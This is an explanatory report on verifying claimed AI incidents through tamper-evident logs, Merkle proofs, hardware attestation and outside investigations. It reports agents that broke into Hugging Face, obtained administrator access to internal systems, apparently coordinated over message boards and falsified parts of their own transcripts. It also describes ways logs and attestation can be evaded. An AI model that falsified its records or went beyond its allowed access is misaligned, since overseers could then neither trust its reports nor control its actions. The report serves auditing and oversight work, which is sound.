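Inventors have long used bound notebooks to prove when they had an idea. They fill numbered, sewn-in pages in order, leave none blank, and have a notary stamp the book regularly. Anyone who tears out a page or squeezes in an entry leaves traces. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for an equivalent for digital files, which people can alter without leaving a trace.

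They started with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash. A developer can therefore give an outsider the hash of a transcript today and show them the transcript next year. The outsider hashes the transcript and checks that the two numbers match. (Very short records need some care. If an entry can only be "yes" or "no", an outsider can hash both words and see which one fits, so the log should add a random number to each entry first.)

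Haber and Stornetta then linked the records, so that each new one contains information from the one before. In a simple hash chain, every entry includes the previous entry's hash. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting 501 changes its hash too, so they would have to rewrite every later entry.

Someone who controls the log can still rewrite it, because a computer can quickly recalculate the whole chain of hashes. But this changes the final hash, so anyone who kept the old one can detect the rewrite. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that only an outside copy of the hash can expose a rewrite by someone with full access.

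### A Merkle tree with four entries

A chain is slow to check because proving that one entry belongs to it may mean going through many others. A Merkle tree is faster to check. It combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the root, is left.

Suppose the utility in the minister's blackout has a log with four entries:

1. 19:01: the agent receives its task.
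2. 19:02: the agent asks to open breaker 7.
3. 19:03: an engineer answers "yes".
4. 19:04: the agent opens breaker 7.

Real hashes are usually 32 bytes long, but this example uses two-digit ones for simplicity. The four entries hash to 14, 52, 37 and 81. The example combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits. Someone who wants the agent to look rogue then changes the engineer's "yes" to "no" in entry 3, which changes that entry's hash from 37 to 60.

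| | Original log | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the entries | 14, 52, 37, 81 | 14, 52, **60**, 81 |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 3 × 14 + 52 = 94 | 94 |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | 3 × 37 + 81 = 192, so 92 | 3 × 60 + 81 = 261, so **61** |
| Root | 3 × 94 + 92 = 374, so 74 | 3 × 94 + 61 = 343, so **43** |

Changing one word makes an authorised action look like defiance, but it also changes the root from 74 to 43. If the utility gave 74 to a court that evening, the court can tell that the altered log is not the original.

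An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log without revealing the other entries. To prove that the engineer said "yes", the utility gives the court entry 3 and the numbers 81 and 94. The court hashes the entry to get 37, combines it with 81 to get 92, and combines 94 with that to get 74.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose the utility adds two more entries, whose hashes combine to 25. It gives the court the 25, and the court calculates the new root from the old one as 3 × 74 + 25 = 247, keeping the last two digits, 47. If someone had altered entry 3 in the meantime, the new root would be 54, which doesn't match the court's result. The two-digit rule is so simple that a cheat could work out a false number leading from 74 to 54, but nobody can feasibly do that with a real hash function.

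An inclusion proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of 1.2 million entries, which might hold a thousand actions by each of 1,200 agents, the proof needs about 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 22 hashes, by the formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021). *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that proving one event is in a log of 80 million takes 3 kilobytes with a tree, compared with perhaps 800 megabytes with a hash chain.

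Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of the certificates browsers use to check that a website, such as a bank's, is genuine. It now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes using the same method to log AI agents' actions. *NovaFabric* (2026) also proposes sealing the record of a whole agent session this way, with a timestamp from a trusted third party.

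The mathematics is therefore well tested, but Crosby and Wallach warn that tampering goes undetected if nobody ever examines the log. Certificates are public, and website owners have a reason to look for false ones issued in their name. Agents' transcripts, however, are mostly secret, and there may be nobody outside the company with a reason to check them.

### Lodging the root with outsiders

An operator has to give the root to outsiders before it has time to rewrite the log. If the utility sends its root to a court at 19:10, it can't later change what it had recorded by then without detection. If it waits a week, the root proves only that the log has stayed the same since the end of that week.

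In a later paper, Stornetta and two colleagues (1992) explained the general rule for dating a document. To prove that it existed before a certain time, someone must use it to cause an event others can observe, such as the printing of its hash in a newspaper. To prove that it did not exist before a certain time, someone must show that it contains information nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

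An operator can lodge roots often at little cost. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log that lodges its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy. If an agent takes one action a second, lodging a root every 1,000 actions leaves up to about 17 minutes of records open to rewriting. Lodging one every ten actions cuts this to ten seconds and would cost about $23 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost blockchain. An operator could still delay lodging a root on purpose and blame a technical fault, so someone outside needs to check that roots arrive on time.

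An operator could also keep two versions of a log and show one to the energy ministry and the other to the court. Each version would pass every check when examined alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can do this, and their standard leaves the solution to other mechanisms. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked a simulated log in this way ten times. The hash chain and the Merkle tree caught none of the forks, but comparing the tree's roots with those already lodged caught all ten.

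Independent witnesses can make it much harder to present conflicting versions of a log. A witness is an outside organisation that signs each new root only after a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the last one it signed, which it can check without reading the entries. Suppose a court accepts a root only if four out of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting logs of the same length would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. They are unlikely to do so if the five are, for example, a university, a rival developer, an insurer, a foreign testing institute and a civil liberties group.

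Witnesses can't stop someone from starting a separate log under another name and presenting it when it becomes useful. Developers should therefore announce which log is theirs, and who witnesses it, before any incident.

### What the method catches

Suppose the utility and the developer both kept logs on the night of the blackout and lodged a root every minute.

| What someone did | Would the log expose it? |
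|---|---|
| Rewrote or deleted entries afterwards | Yes, because the root no longer matches |
| Gave investigators only some of the entries | Yes, if the operator lodged the number of entries with each root |
| Wrote a false entry at the time | No, because the log preserves it like any other |
| Never recorded an event | No, because there is nothing to check |
| Staged an attack and let the log record it | No, because the record of the commands is accurate |

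A tamper-evident log would have helped investigators of the Gulf of Tonkin incident, who received six of 59 relevant reports. If the NSA had deposited a count of the reports and the log's root hash in August 1964, the investigators could have asked for the other 53.

A tamper-evident log is most useful against exaggeration after the event. If the utility's log shows that the agent switched off one substation for forty minutes, the minister can't later obtain a version in which it switched off the whole city. The log also exposes a clumsily staged incident. If the ministry's contractors forge a developer's transcript the next morning, it won't match any root hash the developer lodged the night before.

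Contractors who plan ahead can stage an incident without tampering with the log. They might log in to the control room with the agent's credentials and open the breakers themselves. The utility's log would record the right commands at the right times under the agent's account, and every hash would be correct, even though no model had sent the commands.

The log may also omit a provocation. If it begins when the agent starts work, it won't show who removed the safeguards the day before. It should therefore record changes to the agent's settings, permissions and instructions, and who made them.

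If a worn-out relay caused the blackout, the log should contain no command to open the breakers. But the absence of that command proves something only if the log is complete, and hashes can't establish that. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, although the company's mail system recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used its account.

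The minister's claim that nobody told the model to open the breakers is especially hard to prove from a log. One genuine entry containing such an order would refute it. But if the log contains no order, either nobody gave one or somebody gave one that the log missed. Both cases leave exactly the same log, so no method that uses only the log can tell them apart. Zhao proves this formally and concludes that supporting such a claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

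### Keeping the records out of the model's reach

A model may also falsify its own records. OpenAI's agents did this in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, though only on a small scale as far as the researchers saw. A tamper-evident log could have preserved those false entries unchanged. The records must therefore be made by software the model can't change, on a machine it can't access.

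Common tools for building agents don't do enough to separate running an agent from recording what it does. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 of them and found that in each one the record was written only by the harness, the software that runs the agent and passes its commands to other programs. The researchers then altered some records and asked AI models and a panel of people to read them. The best reader noticed only half of the alterations.

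Adding a second writer helped much more. The researchers kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's record to find what that record had left out or added. Zhao cites a test from the same project in which a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28. The test was small and the errors were planted, but the difference is to be expected, since a hash chain can't detect omissions or fabrications that were in the log from the start.

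In the blackout, the breakers' controllers could provide the second record. If the developer's log shows the agent sending fourteen commands, the controllers should have received the same fourteen. If they received a fifteenth, either someone else sent it or it is missing from the developer's log.

Putting the log on another machine may not be enough. Late in the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store, and they might also have been able to reach a log kept on a similar server. As Bindschaedler and colleagues accept, nobody can trust a log's new entries once an attacker fully controls the machine that writes it. Entries remain protected against changes if their roots had already been sent to outsiders. Investigators should therefore find out when the model could first have reached the log and which software was writing it. Identifying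 the software may require hardware attestation.

### Volume, secrets and privacy

The hashing itself takes little time or storage. The *Agent Flight Recorder* prototype took about 48 microseconds to record an action and used 512 bytes per action, compared with 272 for an ordinary log. At that size, 1.2 million actions would fill about 614 megabytes. The actions were mostly simulated, however, and full transcripts can take up far more space.

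Reading the records costs more. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 worth of free AI model credits to investigate them. They also had to reconstruct the times of many messages, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from their data. A tamper-evident log could have established the order of the entries and shown whether the files were incomplete, but someone would still have had to read them.

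Trade secrets are a reason to restrict access to a log, but not to go without one, because the log's root reveals nothing about the entries. In the July investigation, Wijk and colleagues put more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI let them publish thirty, and they had to paraphrase some of the others. If a root were lodged, researchers could at least prove to a judge that the excerpts they had paraphrased were in the original log.

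Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so a developer can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. They leave the model's reasoning out of the log, partly to protect trade secrets and privacy. In July, leaving it out would have meant losing the main evidence of why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Users' privacy is a stronger objection to keeping full logs. Transcripts from ordinary use can contain people's emails, medical questions and unpublished work. *aiAuthZ* describes a way to make the contents of old entries unreadable while keeping their hashes, so the log still passes its checks. An investigator can then prove that an entry existed but can't learn what it contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether such erasure satisfies European privacy law depends on the circumstances. Internal safety tests seldom need real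 customers' data, so privacy is a poor reason for a developer not to keep full logs of those tests.

Someone also has to keep the records themselves, because nobody can rebuild a lost transcript from its hash. If the developer is the only keeper, it can destroy an embarrassing log and leave the witnesses with proof only that the log once existed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log inside the operator's own systems may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. A ministry seeking control of the developer would be no better as the only keeper. One solution is for a court to hold an encrypted copy while someone else holds the key.

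### What laws and developers require now

The European Union has a logging rule, but it isn't yet in force and doesn't require tamper evidence. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so the rule might cover an agent that controls circuit breakers. The rule probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's July tests, because the act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

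Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may fill some of the gap. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, requires agents' audit records to be tamper-evident, but the draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. By then, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

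No American federal law seems to require tamper-evident logs of AI agents, and no frontier developer seems to have publicly committed to giving the roots of its test logs to outside witnesses. Some cloud services already offer part of the method. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, links summaries of its log files so that customers can detect changes. But customers have to trust Amazon to run it honestly, which would be a problem in a dispute like the one over the December 2025 outage, where Amazon was defending its own product.

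## How hardware attestation works and what it can prove

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed an entry since the operator lodged the root, but not which program wrote the entry. Hardware attestation can help identify the program. A chip signs a statement about the software on its machine, using a key that never leaves the chip. A court can check the signature without trusting the machine's owner, but it has to trust the chip's maker. That is a serious difficulty if the maker's own government is claiming that an AI attacked somebody.

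### How a chip vouches for its software

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The signer signs with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA fuses a private key into its recent AI chips during manufacture, where software cannot read it. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

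When the machine starts, it measures its software, which means hashing each program before running it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of attestation, describes layers of measurement. Permanent code in the machine hashes the start-up program, which hashes the operating system, which can then hash the applications. No program measures itself, so a tampered program can't simply report the hash of the original.

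Many processors combine these hashes into a running total. Suppose they use the two-digit rule from the log example. The start-up program hashes to 14, the operating system to 52 and the agent's software to 37. The total goes from 0 to 14, then 94, then 19 (3 × 94 + 37 = 319, and we keep the last two digits). If someone has altered the agent's software so that it hashes to 60, the total ends at 42. Software can only add new hashes to the total, and with real hashes it can't feasibly turn a wrong total back into the right one.

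To get a report, the person or system checking the machine (the verifier) sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the total. Without the random number, an operator could save a good report from Monday and present it on Friday, after changing the software. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the total with a list of expected values, which Intel calls "golden measurements". In the example, the verifier would accept 19 and reject 42.

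A match shows only that the machine loaded software on the list. If that software has a flaw, an attacker may be able to exploit it at runtime without changing the hash. For example, OpenAI's copy of Artifactory could have passed attestation just before the agents took control of it.

### What a report on an AI chip covers

Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory and stops even the machine's owner from reading or changing it. Intel and AMD make server processors that can protect a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how two generations of NVIDIA's AI chips extend that protection to the work they do for the virtual machine. Companies mainly want this to keep their data secret on rented machines, and they use attestation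 to check that the protection is on before they send anything.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what an attestation report for an AI chip contains, including the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements match the expected ones. None of this identifies the AI model, so a report can be valid without showing which model is running. To cover the model, software inside the protected environment has to hash the weights and add the hash to the signed report.

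*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation, from the physical chip up to the applications, and treats covering the applications as the ideal rather than the norm. Anyone shown an attestation report should therefore ask which level it reaches. Cloud customers can't assume they know the answer, because *SoK* (2025), a survey of public cloud services, found stark differences between what research papers assume about trust and what the services offer.

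### Model X, data centre Y and a bank

Suppose an official announces that model X, running in data centre Y, broke into a bank between 02:10 and 02:40. The developer uses confidential computing, and a university acts as verifier. The university sent the server a random number at 02:00 and another at 03:00, and received a signed report each time.

| Part of the claim | What the two reports add | What else a judge needs |
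|---|---|---|
| The server had loaded model X | Strong support, if they include a hash of the weights | A hash of model X that the developer published earlier |
| Model X was running during the attack | Good support, if both reports contain the same temporary key | Little, if the key is the same |
| The server was in data centre Y | Nothing | A signed statement from the data centre's operator |
| The attack came from that server | Nothing | The bank's records, matched to a log of what the server sent |
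| Nobody told the model to attack | Nothing | A complete record of its instructions |
| Nobody provoked it | A little, if they show which safeguards had loaded | The set-up, and testimony from whoever arranged it |

Each report describes only what the machine had loaded when the report was made. Between the reports at 02:00 and 03:00, someone could have restarted the server with other software and then restored the original. Protected software can rule this out by creating a new temporary key when it starts and keeping it only in encrypted memory. A restart destroys that key, so the same key in both reports implies that the program ran throughout the hour.

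Few operators would have reports from close to the time of an attack. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", so a court might get a single report from three weeks before the attack. A report that investigators request the next morning would be no better, because it would describe the software running then. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a random number dates a report only roughly, since the machine may have taken its measurements long before signing them.

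The traffic is harder to attest. Network cards and switches can now produce reports too, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, but these describe the device's own hardware and software. They would show that a genuine card was running the expected firmware, not that it carried the attack. Proving that would require the attested software to log and sign its outgoing messages, and the bank to find the same messages in its own records.

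Attestation could even make a staged attack more convincing. If anyone can download model X, the official's contractors could run it on genuine chips in a basement, tell it to attack the bank and collect valid attestation reports. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that reports from Intel and AMD processors do not show where the machine is. The contractors would only have to lie about the machine's location and conceal the instructions they gave the model.

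The reports can be more useful for refuting a claim. If the official has named a server, and the university's reports show that it was running an older model all night, the official has the wrong model or the wrong server. However, a developer could hand over reports only from machines that weren't involved in the incident and omit the one that was, so a judge also needs an inventory of the machines.

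### When there is no record at all

A missing attestation record is not evidence for or against a claimed AI incident if nobody was required to keep one. Operators can leave confidential computing off, and neither American federal law nor the EU's AI Act seems to require developers to attest what their machines run. Suppose one server in 50 keeps attestation records, regardless of what happens on it. Then 98% of both true and false claims would come without a record, so a judge couldn't use its absence to tell them apart. For the same reason, it would be unfair to treat a developer as guilty because it can't prove that its model was idle.

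It would be different if the developer had promised hourly reports and they stopped ten minutes before the attack. A crash could still explain the gap, but investigators should find out who was able to stop the reports.

### Testing a model that nobody may copy

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system for a related problem, testing a model when the developer and the tester don't trust each other. The developer encrypts its weights, the tester encrypts its questions, and both send them to a protected environment that neither can look into. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed result, along with hashes of the model, the questions and the testing software.

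The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, on Amazon's servers, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an AI chip running the uncompressed model without protection. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without protection and $0.12 on the AI chip. Protection made the test about 2.2 times as expensive. Most of the 48-fold cost difference from the AI chip came from using ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues thought a version on protected AI chips might reduce the overhead to about five times.

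A test like this could have helped in the Fable dispute. If all the developers had agreed, a protected environment could have run the jailbreak on Fable and its rivals and published only the scores. The same method might let outsiders rerun a withdrawn model, such as the one OpenAI withdrew after the July incident, without anyone obtaining a copy. But recreating that incident would take hundreds of agents and a copy of another company's network, far more than the prototype handled.

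### Overhead and large clusters

The protection slows newer chips much less than older ones. Asad and Grunseid (2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*) compared runs with and without it on one server with eight AI chips. Running a model with the protection was about 1–3% slower when they had configured everything well, and 30–40% slower with some common software that nobody had adapted to it. Training took 10–13% longer in most of their tests, and 24% longer with one lower-precision number format.

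The people who ran the speed tests work for the company Confidential.ai, and they didn't test whether the protection holds. NVIDIA also has a product to sell. It advertises 98% of normal performance in its article, but its own table shows losses of 1% to 7.5%.

It is less clear whether attestation works across a large cluster. Nertney and Mandakolathur described protected eight-chip systems in August 2025, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) was already out of date when it said in April that the protection did not yet cover several AI chips working together. NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat, but a training run on 10,000 chips would fill about 139 of those racks. On the server that Asad and Grunseid tested, the protection blocks the fastest route between AI chips in different machines, and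 they did not measure how much this slows a cluster.

This matters less for a disputed attack than for a disputed training run. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on four chips, so an agent attacking a bank could fit on one attested server. But an attack by 700 agents might involve many servers, and each would need its own reports.

Research on international agreements has mostly dealt with the harder case, in which governments promise to limit training and want to check on each other. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that ordinary inspection would fail because inspectors visiting a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computation from forbidden computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "workload certificates", in which the hardware signs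 a record of each job and the operator declares whether the job trained a model or ran one. An operator could cheat by hiding certificates or using undeclared chips, so inspectors would also have to account for the chips.

These are designs rather than working systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged that attestation on AI chips still needed research before governments could rely on it. The more recent *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) catalogues ways to check compliance with an agreement, but considers only whether they are technically possible, not the legal and sovereignty problems a government might raise.

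### Physical access and stolen keys

Confidential computing protects mainly against attacks by software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) therefore advises judging a machine's physical surroundings separately from its attestation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025 that let someone with access to the inside of a server extract secrets from protected memory. NVIDIA's paper lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats its protection doesn't cover.

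Attackers don't always need physical access to the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root signing secret from an older AMD server chip using software alone. Someone with a chip's signing key can produce valid-looking reports about software that the chip never ran.

Guards protect a data centre well against burglars, but not against its owner or officials with a seizure order. If the government takes over data centre Y after the attack on the bank, government staff can open every server. A judge should give more weight to reports that outsiders received before the takeover than to those the government produces afterwards.

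### The maker and its government

Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation into several jobs, including vouching for the chip, publishing the expected values and checking the evidence. One organisation may do more than one of these jobs. NVIDIA does all three for its AI chips, and also runs the service verifiers use to check whether a certificate is still valid.

A dishonest chipmaker could certify a key that isn't in any chip, sign firmware that reports false measurements, or revoke the certificate of a chip whose evidence was inconvenient. Nobody has shown that NVIDIA has done any of this, and it would risk its business if it were caught. But a verifier who relies on NVIDIA's certificates and services might not be able to detect it.

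This weakness matters most when the government makes the claim, because it may be able to compel the chip's maker to help. It may not matter much when one company accuses another, because the accuser usually can't give the maker orders. Google is an exception because it designs many of its own AI chips and would be both maker and suspect in a dispute about its models.

It is uncertain how much help an American government could force a chipmaker to give. In February 2016, a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the order. A judge would be much less likely to order a company to forge evidence. But officials could ask for something that sounds harmless, such as special firmware for "maintaining" the servers they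 had seized. They could also apply pressure without going to court, since the Commerce Department decides which chips NVIDIA may sell to China.

A forged report would still have to agree with the bank's records, and the engineers who made it might reveal the forgery. The developer can also protect itself by sending each report to outside witnesses as soon as the chip signs it, as it would with the root of a log. If officials later forced NVIDIA to certify a false report, the witnesses would still have the true one. This doesn't help if the government had NVIDIA's cooperation before the incident.

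### Remedies and how far they have got

One remedy, already partly in use, is to depend on more than one chipmaker. A protected server may combine an Intel processor with an NVIDIA chip, and Intel describes two independent verifiers for such a machine, one run by each company. Someone forging a complete report would need to deceive or control both verifiers. This protects well against one dishonest company but less well against the US government, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. The government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025.

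Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware, so that each side can later choose which result to believe. They have not built this, and it would make secrets less safe, because one compromised chip could leak both the model and the test questions. It also works only for tests, because nobody can go back and run the bank attack on a second maker's chips.

Open-source firmware would let outsiders inspect the software that produces the measurements. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* notes that national cybersecurity agencies have recommended it. Open firmware doesn't fully solve the problem as long as the maker controls the signatures, and NVIDIA's chips run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

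*Proof of Cloud* and *TEE Anchor* propose adding a second signature from an organisation that vouches for the machine, such as the cloud company that houses it. This would guard against the contractors' basement setup, because they couldn't get data centre Y's signature. It wouldn't help if the government controlled data centre Y.

The most ambitious proposal would give several governments joint control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip together with a small separate processor that checks how the chip is used. The processor's design would be open to everyone, and the enclosure would have to resist tampering even by states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that engineers could fit the processor to existing chips, and that the chip might destroy itself if someone tried to extract the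 key. All of this remains a proposal, and according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), nothing like it is likely to happen unless major governments become convinced that AI is extremely dangerous.

The same device could enforce rules by blocking the chip from doing forbidden work. The proposal leaves open who would set those rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. If a single government could set them, an official with a false story about a bank could stop the data centre's chips through a rule change instead of having to seize the data centre.

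## Who can check a claimed AI incident, and on what terms

Logs and signed reports help only if someone other than the claimant can read them. No American agency seems to have both the legal power to demand immediate access to a developer's records and the staff to interpret them, so outside checks mostly depend on private agreements. The best documented is the one OpenAI made after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

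### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI was under pressure to allow an outside investigation. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI safety researchers had many questions the company had not answered. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, had posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let him investigate with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, so at least one of the three investigators had already raised difficult questions in public.

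Wijk and colleagues took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models to search the records. The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. This question was fair because many of the tasks were impossible, but it was also the most likely to shift some of the blame from OpenAI to the people who built the benchmark.

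Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and how well the company had investigated it. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the further damage the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not look into whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

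They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to rely on the company to supply the data they asked for. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected, and received about 200 more when they asked. On a second visit, in early August, they tested how complete this set was. They took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agent that had written each one, but could find it for only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

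OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The transcripts were chosen by a simple search that the investigators could check. They learned only on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, its report would have relied on a small selection made by the company under investigation and would have missed the tampering.

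An official can ask for the same test in other cases. In the minister's blackout, investigators could draw 100 commands at random from the utility's log and ask the developer for the transcript behind each one. If the developer can produce all 100, the investigators can be about 95% confident that it has transcripts for at least 97% of the commands in the log.

### What the investigators could not rule out

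OpenAI stated that nobody had redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that anyone had, but they could not search the company's systems to confirm it. Besides the doubts about other models and about their AI assistant, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that:

- agents had deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, though they thought this unlikely;
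- agents had falsified transcripts more subtly than in the small, obvious tests that the investigators found;
- agents had managed to rewrite their past records after 13 July;
- some agents had tried harder to deceive people than the few examples suggested.

Their AI assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators worried that its summaries might excuse the agents' deception or make their teamwork sound more impressive than it was. People should therefore be cautious about citing the report's anecdotes, whether to play the incident down or to inflate it.

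### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics thought that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that a company has too much influence over reports if it can redact one and refuse the next. Some wanted access like that of air-crash investigators. The US National Transportation Safety Board can enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas. An aircraft maker usually takes part in the board's investigation because it knows the aircraft best, but the board chooses the questions and publishes the findings.

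The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, were more favourable, calling the inquiry an "excellent precedent" and praising OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. But they also admitted that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this had affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

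OpenAI could remove anything from the report that was not already public, and it sent four rounds of comments or cuts in August. The published report still described hundreds of agents attacking another company, and it gave a different explanation from OpenAI's for why they did so. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report.

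OpenAI's choice of questions probably mattered more than its cuts. The inquiry provides good evidence about what the agents did, but it provides very little about what OpenAI's staff knew or when. A similar inquiry into a claim that people staged or provoked an incident would have to cover the staff too.

The day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a fuller list of what a proper investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the outside investigators got most of the transcripts and some interviews, but could not run the main model or examine how the behaviour arose in training. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months,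 and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

A statement that no important redactions were made needs careful reading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, acknowledges that companies removed interesting supporting details, but METR did not qualify its statement because of these removals. METR also offered the companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without publicity. It said its need for good relations had also influenced that choice.

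### More access, with redactions

Anthropic agreed to broader terms in October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, says that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get narrower terms, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

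Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own reviewers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on companies operationally because it cannot do this work unless they give it access.

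Evaluators who rely on a company's voluntary access can still disagree with it publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about that estimate, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR drew on about 11 weeks of data and interviews, far longer than anyone judging a shutdown order would have.

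### Ten possible checkers

The table compares evaluators such as METR with nine other groups that could test a claim made by a developer or its critics.

| Checker | What it can see | Independence | Technical skill | Speed | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Its own logs | Good, unless it does business with the developer | Varies | Days | High |
| Cloud or network provider | Traffic, accounts, bills | Often an investor or supplier | High | Hours to days | Contracts and privacy law limit it |
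| Rival developer | Any model on public sale | It competes with the accused | Very high | Days | High |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Relies on future access | High | Weeks | Subject to redaction |
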